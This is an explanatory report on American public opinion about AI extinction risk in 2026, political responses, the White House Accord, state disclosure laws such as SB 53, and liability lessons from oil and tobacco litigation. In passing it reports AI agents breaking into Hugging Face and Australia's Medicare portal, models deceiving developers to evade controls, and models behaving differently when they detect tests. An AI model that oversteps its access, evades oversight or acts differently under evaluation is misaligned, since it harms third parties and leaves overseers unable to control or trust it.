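The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harms came in May, when participants who read them thought those harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June study. In February, the same headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in June thought immediate harms were much more likely than extinction, whichever headlines they read.

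Worrying about one danger therefore doesn't seem to make people worry less about another, at least in the few minutes after they read five headlines. But the experiments cannot show whether talk of extinction takes attention from other subjects in legislatures and newspapers, which have limited time and space. They also took place two years before the heavy coverage of autumn 2026.

Hoes and Gilardi varied what the headlines said but not who gave the warning, so their results cannot show whether people respond differently to a chief executive, an academic and a former employee. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same warning and changing only the speaker's name and what they had to gain or lose. The mayoral experiment suggests that Jacob Coxon, having resigned, would be more persuasive than Amodei. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that one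 of Coxon's posts had more than 172 million views, but this doesn't show how many people believed him.

### What Americans told pollsters

Estimates of how many Americans fear extinction depend heavily on the wording of the question. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters for *The Argument*, a magazine, three months before Coxon resigned. *Politico* commissioned an online poll of 2,064 adults in the week after he resigned, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out at the end of September. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an October survey by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling company Ipsos.

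| Poll | Date in 2026 | View of the danger | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | AI poses a significant risk of this | 20% |
| Politico | 13–15 September | AI poses a moderate risk of this | 26% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% |
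| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Somewhat concerned | 35% |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | October | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Quinnipiac's two figures add up to 73 per cent, but many of these people may think extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent could reasonably be very concerned. The 17 per cent who told *Politico*'s pollsters that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity are more pessimistic than most of the researchers who have warned of the risk. Even Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI who is much more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger, puts the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

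Americans worry more about other risks from AI than about extinction. In the October poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 per cent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who brought up the film *Terminator* but said he was most worried about losing his job.

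Even people who feared extinction did not usually treat it as an urgent political issue, at least before September. In the June survey, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI. This is one reason politicians could ignore warnings of extinction with little risk.

Most Americans also distrust the people who give the warnings. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 per cent had not much. Since 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, at least 47 per cent must have been concerned and had little or no trust in these leaders. A person can believe a company's warning and still doubt that the company will act responsibly. The poll did not ask what people trusted or distrusted the leaders to do. Many people probably formed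 their fears without the companies' help. Capital Brief describes the executives as baffled that the public believed them.

This distrust goes together with strong support for rules. According to Quinnipiac, 86 per cent would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Because the question mentioned this drawback, the result is more convincing than one from a poll that asks only whether safety is good.

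Support for slowing down also varies with the options pollsters offer. When Quinnipiac offered four, 47 per cent chose slowing down, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. In *Politico*'s poll, 48 per cent supported a pause and 31 per cent opposed it. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said a slowdown would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. At the end of the month, 64 per cent told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing "too fast".

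Some of these people also want the United States to stay ahead of China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that most thought the country had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop development completely. But when Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 per cent said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries, while 23 per cent put staying ahead first. President Trump can truthfully claim public support for competing with China, but the evidence suggests that most people would accept somewhat slower development for the sake of safety.

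Concern about losing control of AI is also common outside the United States. From 3 to 6 November, Naked Science and Russian Field asked 1,800 adults in Russia online whether fears that AI could escape human control were justified or exaggerated. The newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* reported that 59 per cent thought them justified and 31 per cent exaggerated. Older Russians were the most worried, whereas in the United States the Associated Press poll found that young adults were more likely than people over 60 to think AI was moving too fast.

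### Opinion before and after September 2026

Answers to the few questions that pollsters asked in the same form before and after the September warnings changed little, so the warnings probably don't explain all of this anxiety. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September the figure was 53 per cent. The two results are practically the same, since the March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points, according to *Public anxiety surges as AI integration outpaces trust*.

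In polls by Reuters and Ipsos, the share of respondents who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. But if both polls had about 1,300 participants, chance alone could easily produce a difference of three points.

Both questions were about AI's effects in general, so someone who already thought that AI did more harm than good could have become much more afraid of extinction in September without changing their answer. The 27 per cent who thought extinction likely in June cannot be compared with the 33 per cent who saw a high risk in October, because the questions differed and the earlier poll included only registered voters. The available polls therefore do not show whether fear of extinction rose.

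Many Americans were uneasy about AI before the one-sentence statement on extinction was published. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reported that 54 per cent of 1,819 adults thought AI would threaten humanity, while 31 per cent thought it would help. The poll ended on 22 May 2023, eight days before the statement, though the open letter of March may have influenced respondents.

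Later that year the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72 per cent of 1,001 Americans wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 82 per cent did not trust the companies to regulate themselves. Jack Clark of Anthropic said the results appeared to show that elite and popular opinion diverged. At the time, Sam Altman was telling *The Atlantic* that citizens of democracies should cheer on OpenAI's success. By September 2026 he and Amodei were asking for something most voters had wanted three years earlier.

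The polls taken in between showed a similar pattern. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported that 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if that meant slower progress. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens, and 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Bloomberg Government also reported that the share who expected more harm than good from AI rose by 11 per cent, presumably meaning percentage points, between April 2025 and March 2026. Answers to the two repeated questions changed much less than that in September.

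The warnings may have influenced what the public discussed more than what it believed. In the Reuters poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. In 1998, API's planners set out to change what voters thought about climate science. Altman and Amodei, by contrast, were addressing a public that already shared much of their concern, so they mainly had to persuade politicians to act on it.

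### The answers from Washington

The Week reports that Trump called the warnings "a hoax" and said the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. He added, "whoever wins with AI wins." His concern about China could be a serious argument against a slowdown even if the danger were real, but it does not support his claim that the danger is made up.

In a social media post reported by the Russian newspaper *Kommersant*, he also wrote that those who say AI will destroy the world and data centres will damage neighbourhoods are the same people who recently said climate change would end the world. He called them revolutionaries in the service of a bad cause.

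This is wrong about many of the people who have warned about AI, who include Elon Musk, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the researchers who work for them. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, have both called for federal action. Trump is asking voters to judge a danger by whether they like the people who describe it. Even if the same people had given both warnings, that would not make either one false, and warming has happened much as Exxon's scientists expected.

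The comparison could still make AI a more partisan issue. In the October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. However, CBS News found that views of AI did not closely follow party. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, weeks after Trump had dismissed the idea. In the same poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

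Vice President JD Vance's response is harder for the companies to answer because he took them at their word. He argued that those building the most advanced models already have the power to prevent bad outcomes. "If you're building Frankenstein," he said, "stop." A company has that power over its own models but not over a rival's.

Vance's advice also conflicts with Trump's policy, because if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, the United States would lose some of the lead over China that Trump says it must keep. By taking both positions, the administration can tell a worried company to stop and tell voters that stopping would be dangerous, without having to regulate anyone.

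Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said industries could "self-regulate" and that hurried laws would lose "the race to China". House Democrats wanted to cancel a planned recess to pass AI rules. John Kennedy, a Republican senator, proposed a bill requiring companies to include a "kill switch" in their models, and Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. Kennedy's proposal is far less ambitious, because a kill switch would leave companies free to build whatever they liked and would help only if the model had not escaped to computers the company did not control.

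Other people outside the industry suggested ways for competitors and governments to cooperate. Henry Paulson and Robert Rubin, former Treasury secretaries, proposed an AI cooperation treaty between the United States and China, according to The Irish Times. They also proposed a presidential working group modelled on one for financial markets, where competing companies can share facts without breaking competition law.

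In October Pointer reported that none of the proposed measures was likely to advance soon. The House was in recess until November, and voters were due to elect a new Congress on 3 November. Neither party had a clear advantage with voters on AI. When the Associated Press asked them which party they trusted to do a better job with it, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither.

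### Two readings of the same warning

In September, editorials in the *Financial Times* and *National Review*, a conservative American magazine, drew opposite conclusions from the same announcements. The Week summarises both. The *Financial Times* thought the world should listen to the executives because they had been "competing hell-for-leather to advance AI". It wrote, "It is time to act," and hoped for a "watershed moment".

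*National Review* was suspicious of "early movers who call for government regulation". It argued that Amodei and Altman would benefit if the government protected their leading position and turned their companies into something like utilities. It acknowledged that the executives might know of troubling developments they had not revealed, but said a slowdown would help China and other adversaries.

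The disagreement resembles the mayoral experiment. The *Financial Times* gave a call to slow down more weight because it thought the call went against the executives' interests, while *National Review* gave it less because it thought the call served those interests. The two editorials differed over what the executives stood to gain, so neither needed new evidence about how AI systems behave.

In the 1990s, oil companies gave politicians an excuse to doubt the danger of climate change. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have removed part of that excuse for AI by saying the danger is serious, but their warnings also make it natural to ask why they don't stop developing it.

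AI developers' public warnings also give politicians two new reasons not to act. Politicians who trust the companies can argue that people so worried about their own product will be careful with it, and leave them to regulate themselves. Those who distrust the companies can call the warnings a trick to obtain favourable rules, and refuse to pass any. Johnson's answer is close to the first position and *National Review*'s is close to the second. Oil executives, by contrast, usually needed politicians to believe them in order to avoid regulation.

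Binding rules appeal most to people who accept the warning but do not trust the companies to act on it. Polls suggest that much of the public holds this view, and the House Democrats and Sanders apparently do too. AI leaders are in an awkward position when they encourage it. Amodei can ask the public to believe his warnings, but his case for outside evaluators depends on people not relying on his assurances about safety.

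The companies do not all want the same thing, which makes inaction easier to defend. When President Bush rejected the Kyoto treaty in 2001, he gave the Global Climate Coalition what it had campaigned for. In 2026 Trump refused what Amodei and Altman had asked for, but his position suited Nvidia and other companies that had opposed a slowdown.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the risks. The Pulse of NH reports that Trump described the accord as a "constitution" that the companies would use to police themselves. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

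Auditors whom a company does not control could test its safety claims, a practice called third-party evaluation. The value of these tests would depend on what the auditors could see and publish, and on what happened after a bad report. A company that failed an audit might have to delay its model under a binding law, but under the accord it could release the model anyway and accept the damage to its reputation.

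The signatures are also weak evidence of what each company believes. Meta and Nvidia signed although their leaders have mostly played down the danger, and both may have supported a voluntary accord because it was better for them than a law. Anthropic may have signed because some checks were better than none. Signatures on the 2023 statement on extinction are similarly weak evidence.

The accord also suited a government that did not want to regulate. Johnson had said the industry could regulate itself, and now its leading companies had promised to do so. The *Financial Times* column in The Irish Times had listed a wish to forestall outside regulation among the motives a cynic might suspect. The accord could help do that even if some companies had signed it in good faith, because a member of Congress could cite it as a reason to wait.

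The columnist guessed that nothing much would happen. He thought the companies could not restrain themselves while they competed, and that national security would give governments an excuse not to act. A serious but survivable disaster might change this, he thought, just as the harm from the drug thalidomide led Britain to regulate medicines in the 1960s. The break-in at Hugging Face had frightened many people in the industry, but it had not had the same effect in Washington.

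Requests for a law continued after the accord. In November, less than two months after his company signed it, Amodei published his second essay, which called for binding legislation.

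## How disclosure rules and courts treat what companies know

Amodei was asking Congress for a law, but a few states had already passed their own. California's law drew partly on the history of the oil and tobacco industries.

### California's lessons from oil and tobacco

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked three scholars to advise California on governing advanced AI. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* the following June (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report gives tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of industries that knew more about the danger of their products than they told the public.

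In 1954 cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while their private research confirmed that smoking was harmful. When the first federal tobacco rule required a health warning on packets in 1966, the companies lobbied for a single mild line. They also fought a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to make their files public. Under a 1998 settlement, the four largest companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

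Bommasani and colleagues cite the 1968 report for API, Exxon's climate models and API's 1980 booklet. They conclude from the oil and tobacco industries that governments should get AI developers to publish what they know about risk, and should help independent evaluators check it, an approach they call "trust but verify". They argue that publication is not enough, because tobacco companies misled the public even when good evidence was available. Outside evaluators are also more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and have no commercial ties to it.

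The oil industry's history supports disclosure more than it supports outside evaluation. An audit of Exxon would have revealed what the company believed, which would have embarrassed it when it later called the science unclear. But the audit would have taught people little about the climate, because independent scientists had already reached the same conclusions as Exxon's. This weakens the claim by Bommasani and colleagues that third-party assessment could have helped politicians make better decisions about energy. Outside evaluation is more useful for AI, because only the developer has the unreleased model.

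Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as oil or tobacco companies. They note that many American developers have called for transparency and published safety frameworks, but write that only time will tell whether real accountability follows.

They also cite figures that suggest why open warnings do not replace disclosure. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 developers on how much they told the public. On average, the developers scored 47 per cent for information about risks and 31 per cent for information about their efforts to reduce those risks.

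### What the state laws require

California adopted part of this advice in September 2025 with *SB 53*. The law's strictest rules apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which Alex Bores sponsored and Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, is similar.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
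|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public sees | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments with each new frontier model | A safety framework |
| What the state receives | Summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours |
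| Who checks | The attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue; no compulsory audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

SB 53 requires companies to report the results of their assessments as well as their methods, so a similar rule would have covered Exxon's private judgement of climate science. However, companies write the summaries themselves, and the law exempts summaries about internal models from public records requests.

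California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping somebody make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Extinction could qualify. The single-incident requirement would rule out climate change, and also the outcome Altman fears, in which people cede control of the future to AI, if that happened gradually.

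Companies have to report even less about what has already gone wrong. Under California's SB 53, most kinds of incident must be reported only if they involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe as the law defines it. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face or entered Australia's Medicare portal, so unless that exception applied, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to tell California about either incident.

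SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds. The ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance. Under the strong version of the hype explanation, developers warn of catastrophes they do not believe in, which might break this law. The attorney general would struggle to prove a violation, because nobody can show that a 10 per cent forecast of extinction is wrong. It would be much easier to prove that a developer had falsely claimed its safeguards were running.

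Supporters of SB 53 made substantial concessions to reduce opposition. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists them. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of their internal models confidential. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, a date the committee had chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

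California therefore kept the advice about disclosure and dropped most of the advice about checking. The smaller penalty also matters. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, so it took in about $1 million every 16 minutes. Such a company would probably worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit than about the fine.

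In 2025 legislators in Illinois and New York were also considering bills that included annual third-party audits, as Bommasani and colleagues reported. Illinois later passed an audit law, but New York left compulsory audits out of the RAISE Act. An auditor can check whether a company follows its published framework, which readers can't tell from the framework alone. But an audit against a company's own framework would not show whether the framework was strict enough.

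In September 2026, California adopted two laws on who may audit AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law will have to register, a requirement originally set to start in 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that could impair their judgement. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says the state cannot expect industry to "simply grade its own homework". Developers can still assess their own systems instead of hiring an auditor, although an audit may reduce their liability if their AI causes harm.

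### What embedded evaluators could check

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued an order that raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators the week before. Evaluators with the same access as employees could read internal records and watch training as it happens, whereas an ordinary tester may see only a finished model.

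An embedded evaluator could check whether a company acts on the risks its chief executive warns about in public. Reuters reported that Anthropic said about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work in one sample week in July. Anthropic chose the week and decided what counted as safety. An evaluator could look at the other 51 weeks and ask whether some of the work Anthropic counted as safety was really meant to make the models more useful. An evaluator could also check whether training had stopped during a pause, whether the monitoring a company described was switched on, and whether the company had reported every incident it knew about.

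Outside evaluators would still be unable to learn some important facts. No internal record contains the true probability of extinction, and reading all of Amodei's messages would show only what he believed. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes Anthropic's admission in its prospectus that this is "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", and an outsider with the company's access would have much the same problem.

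The evaluators' independence would matter as much as their access. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know how long outside testers had with a model, whether the developer paid them and what they were free to disclose. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company can also ask evaluators to leave, which would at least warn everyone else if the evaluators could disclose it.

Evaluators also need employees to talk to them, but SB 53 does little to protect employees who do. It protects staff responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents from retaliation only when they report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list does not include METR, an outside evaluator. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. If that was the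 reason, this part of the law would probably not have helped him.

### ExxonMobil in court

An embedded evaluator could notice a false statement in time to correct it. Courts usually examine such statements years later, and they need to know who relied on them, or might have, and what harm they did. A company can also contradict its own scientists without breaking any law.

New York's case against ExxonMobil concerned what the company told investors about carbon costs, a much narrower issue than climate denial, and it failed partly for that reason. The state's attorney general sued in 2018 under the Martin Act, a securities law that does not require proof of intent to deceive. ExxonMobil had told investors that its planning allowed for the future cost of carbon emissions. The state said the company had used lower figures for some projects than the ones it described to investors, which made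 the projects look safer. ExxonMobil answered that it used one set of figures to estimate how climate policy would affect demand for oil and gas, and another to estimate what a particular project would have to pay for its emissions.

In December 2019 Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for ExxonMobil, finding that the state had not proved that the company made any misstatement important enough to mislead a reasonable investor. The state had produced no investor who said the figures had misled him. Ostrager said he was deciding a securities case and was not absolving ExxonMobil of responsibility for climate change. The company can fairly cite the ruling against the charge that it kept two sets of books, but the court did not try the charge that it misled the public about climate science.

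Massachusetts chose a law better suited to that charge. In 2019 its attorney general sued ExxonMobil, accusing it of misleading customers about its fuels' effect on the climate and investors about how climate change could affect its business. Under the state's consumer protection law, a statement can be deceptive if it would tend to mislead an ordinary buyer. The internal documents can help show that the company knew its statements were misleading. In 2022 the state's highest court rejected an attempt by ExxonMobil to have the case dismissed early. No jury has heard it yet. Joseph Weissman's testimony about fuel from algae may be especially useful to the state, because he says he told the company that a specific, fairly recent claim was false.

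The case with the widest consequences began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company that owns refineries in the state, for selling fossil fuels while misleading the public about the danger. According to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid* (2026), Boulder wants the companies to help pay for damaged infrastructure, emergency services and harm to public health. The companies deny wrongdoing. Mondaq's *Climate Change and State Authority* lists claims including nuisance, trespass and civil conspiracy, all under Colorado law.

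Colorado's Supreme Court let the case proceed in May 2025, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The justices must decide whether federal law bars state claims for injuries caused by greenhouse gases that cross state and national borders. They also asked whether they could hear the appeal, because the Colorado courts had not finished with the case.

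The companies, with support from the Trump administration, argue that pollution across state borders is a federal matter, which Congress dealt with in the Clean Air Act. They say earlier rulings limit a state's power to apply its own law to pollution that comes in from elsewhere. In their view, Boulder is trying to make Colorado law govern emissions around the world. Boulder replies that it wants compensation for injuries in Colorado that it says deception helped cause, and that it is not regulating anyone's emissions. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* points out that Boulder's position is stronger if the justices see this as a case about deception rather than pollution.

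Both descriptions are incomplete. Boulder accuses the companies of lying, but lies don't directly cause floods or fires, so Boulder has to show that the companies' statements led people to burn more fuel, that burning the extra fuel warmed the planet, and that this warming caused damage in Colorado. The companies are right that the damage results from emissions around the world. But the Clean Air Act mainly regulates what people put into the air, and it is hard to see why it should protect a company from the consequences of misleading its customers.

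The argument did not clearly favour either side. CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit* reports that Justice Brett Kavanaugh repeatedly cited four rulings since 1972 that treat pollution that crosses state borders as a federal matter. Common Dreams (2026), which sympathises with Boulder, emphasised the doubts of other justices. Chief Justice John Roberts said that states often hear cases about conduct elsewhere. Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit with those against tobacco and opioid companies and asked why federal law should block only this one.

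Justice Samuel Alito withdrew from the case, so the court could split four to four, which would leave the Colorado ruling in place. The court had not ruled by 20 November, when Andrée, Christensen and Paul (2026), in *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules*, called its decision "forthcoming". Common Dreams expects a decision by the end of June 2027.

The Supreme Court's ruling in the Boulder case could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims continue, according to Kusnetz (2026) in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*. Common Dreams counts nearly 60 similar suits. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future* reports that some state courts have dismissed such cases because of federal law, while others have paused theirs to wait for the justices. Even if Boulder wins, it will still have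 to prove its accusations at trial.

The case could also affect AI developers. If the oil companies win because of the Clean Air Act, the ruling will do little to help AI developers, since Congress has passed no comparable law on frontier AI. A broad ruling that one state cannot apply its law to a nationwide problem would help them far more, because a model trained in California can cause damage in every other state.

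### Warnings to investors and users

Courts have rarely had to consider the opposite case, in which a company publicly warns that its product could be catastrophic and then sells it. How the warning affects the company's liability probably depends on who sues.

Anthropic investors who lost money in an AI disaster would have the weakest complaint, because they could hardly claim that the company had not warned them. Besides warning of existential risk, its prospectus says the company could face lawsuits over harm from its models, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports.

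A prospectus can still mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Federal appeals judges in California let shareholders pursue claims of this kind against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023. Anthropic reduced this risk by mentioning recent cybersecurity incidents in its filing, but the same candor could help other people sue the company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, a warning that a lawyer for someone injured by one of those models would want to show a jury.

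Users might sue for failure to warn. American manufacturers generally have to tell users about foreseeable dangers that are not obvious, so that people can avoid them or decide not to buy. A public warning that "AI could kill everyone" may not satisfy this duty, because it is of little use to a hospital that wants to know whether an agent might delete its records. A system card that describes how often and when a model exceeds its instructions is a much better warning in law because a customer can act on it.

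Courts often will not let a company rely on a warning, even a good one, if it could reasonably have made its product safer. They also have not settled whether an AI model is a "product" under product liability law. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The parties later reached a settlement, so no jury decided the claims.

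A warning required by law can end up protecting the company that gives it, as happened with tobacco. In *Cipollone v. Liggett* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the federal law on cigarette labels prevented smokers from claiming under state law that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, though they could still sue for deliberate fraud. An AI company might similarly welcome a mild federal disclosure rule if it blocked stronger claims in the states. SB 53 does not have this effect, because it leaves people's other legal rights intact.

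### Negligence and foreseeability

A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and somebody suffers as a result. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. It is careless to skip a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose, for example, that a developer could spend another month testing a model, at a cost of $300 million, and that this would cut the chance of a $20 billion accident from 5 per cent to 3. The testing would save 0.02 × $20 billion = $400 million on average, so skipping it would be negligent. If the chance fell only from 0.5 per cent to 0.3, the saving would be $40 million and skipping it would be reasonable.

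Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but the formula explains why a public warning can hurt a company in court. The warning is evidence of how large the company believed P and L to be. An executive who has called AI extremely dangerous cannot easily tell a jury that he thought an accident too unlikely to justify a month of testing. American courts can often admit employees' statements about their work as evidence against their employer. But Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is for extinction and is weak evidence of the chance that a particular agent will break into a particular company, so a judge could decide that it would alarm jurors more than inform them.

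A warning can also help a company that acts on it. If Anthropic identified a danger, published it and delayed a model until it had reduced the risk, it would have good evidence that it took reasonable care. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey of the research organisation RAND, concludes that developers could face substantial liability under existing law, especially if they neglect the industry's leading safety practices.

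An AI company might answer that all its rivals took the same risks. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand rejected a similar defence from the owners of tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, and few tug owners supplied them. Hand held that a whole industry can fall behind what is reasonable. By that reasoning, a developer could not excuse its haste by pointing to the race with its rivals.

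Negligence law is less useful for challenging a company's decision to build advanced AI at all. Courts normally compare what the defendant did with some precaution it could have taken, and seldom ask whether the defendant should have been in that business. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. The company would then pay for the harm even if it had been careful.

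AI leaders' statements would help a plaintiff who made that argument. One test is whether a serious danger remains after everyone has taken reasonable care, and Hubinger has said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Another is whether the activity is common. A developer could point to the millions of people who use chatbots every day, and the plaintiff could reply that very few companies train chatbots. No court appears to have accepted Weil's proposal.

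Negligence also requires that the defendant should have been able to foresee the general kind of harm that occurred, though not every detail. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody could expect hundreds of AI agents to attack an outside company together. That defence would be very difficult after the Hugging Face incident. Amodei has also predicted in an essay that a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within a year. If one of Anthropic's models did something similar, the essay would be obvious evidence that the harm was foreseeable.

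A vague warning of extinction is less damaging to a company in court than a specific warning, because it does not make every accident foreseeable. A person who followed bad medical advice from a chatbot would gain little from showing that its maker feared human extinction. So the warnings that most help the public, because they say what might happen and when, also most help someone suing the company.

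Companies have a reason to say less when their written records can become evidence. Exxon's lawyers would have had an easier case if Cohen had never written his letter, and an AI company's lawyers may well advise its researchers to be careful about what they put in writing. Mandatory disclosure helps because a company cannot lawfully skip a required risk report to avoid creating evidence, though it may still write the report vaguely. Under SB 53, a large developer commits a violation if it breaks its own framework, so a framework that promises very little is the safest legally.

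### People who never agreed to the risk

Customers and investors can read a company's warning and decide not to buy or invest, but Hugging Face had no such choice because it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point about society as a whole. Drivers can reduce their own danger by wearing a seat belt, but individuals cannot "opt out" of AI's wider effects by not using it.

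Merely having heard of a risk does not usually count in law as accepting it. A bystander can sue a careless driver even if he knows that cars kill people, and California has let bystanders sue the makers of defective products since 1969. An AI developer's public warnings would therefore be a poor defence against a stranger whom its model had harmed. No court appears to have ruled on how a developer's warnings of extinction affect its liability to customers or strangers.

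Lawsuits cannot remedy extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. A smaller catastrophe could also cost far more than the company that caused it could pay. Weil suggests that courts should use punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, when a lesser accident shows that a company had risked something much worse. Suppose an accident costs $100 million, and the same kind of conduct has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion, so the company would pay that much in addition to the $100 million. This would give it a reason to prevent the disaster.

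American courts would find this difficult under existing law. The Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they would be exactly ten times. A jury would also need an estimate of the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and the industry employs the people best placed to give one.
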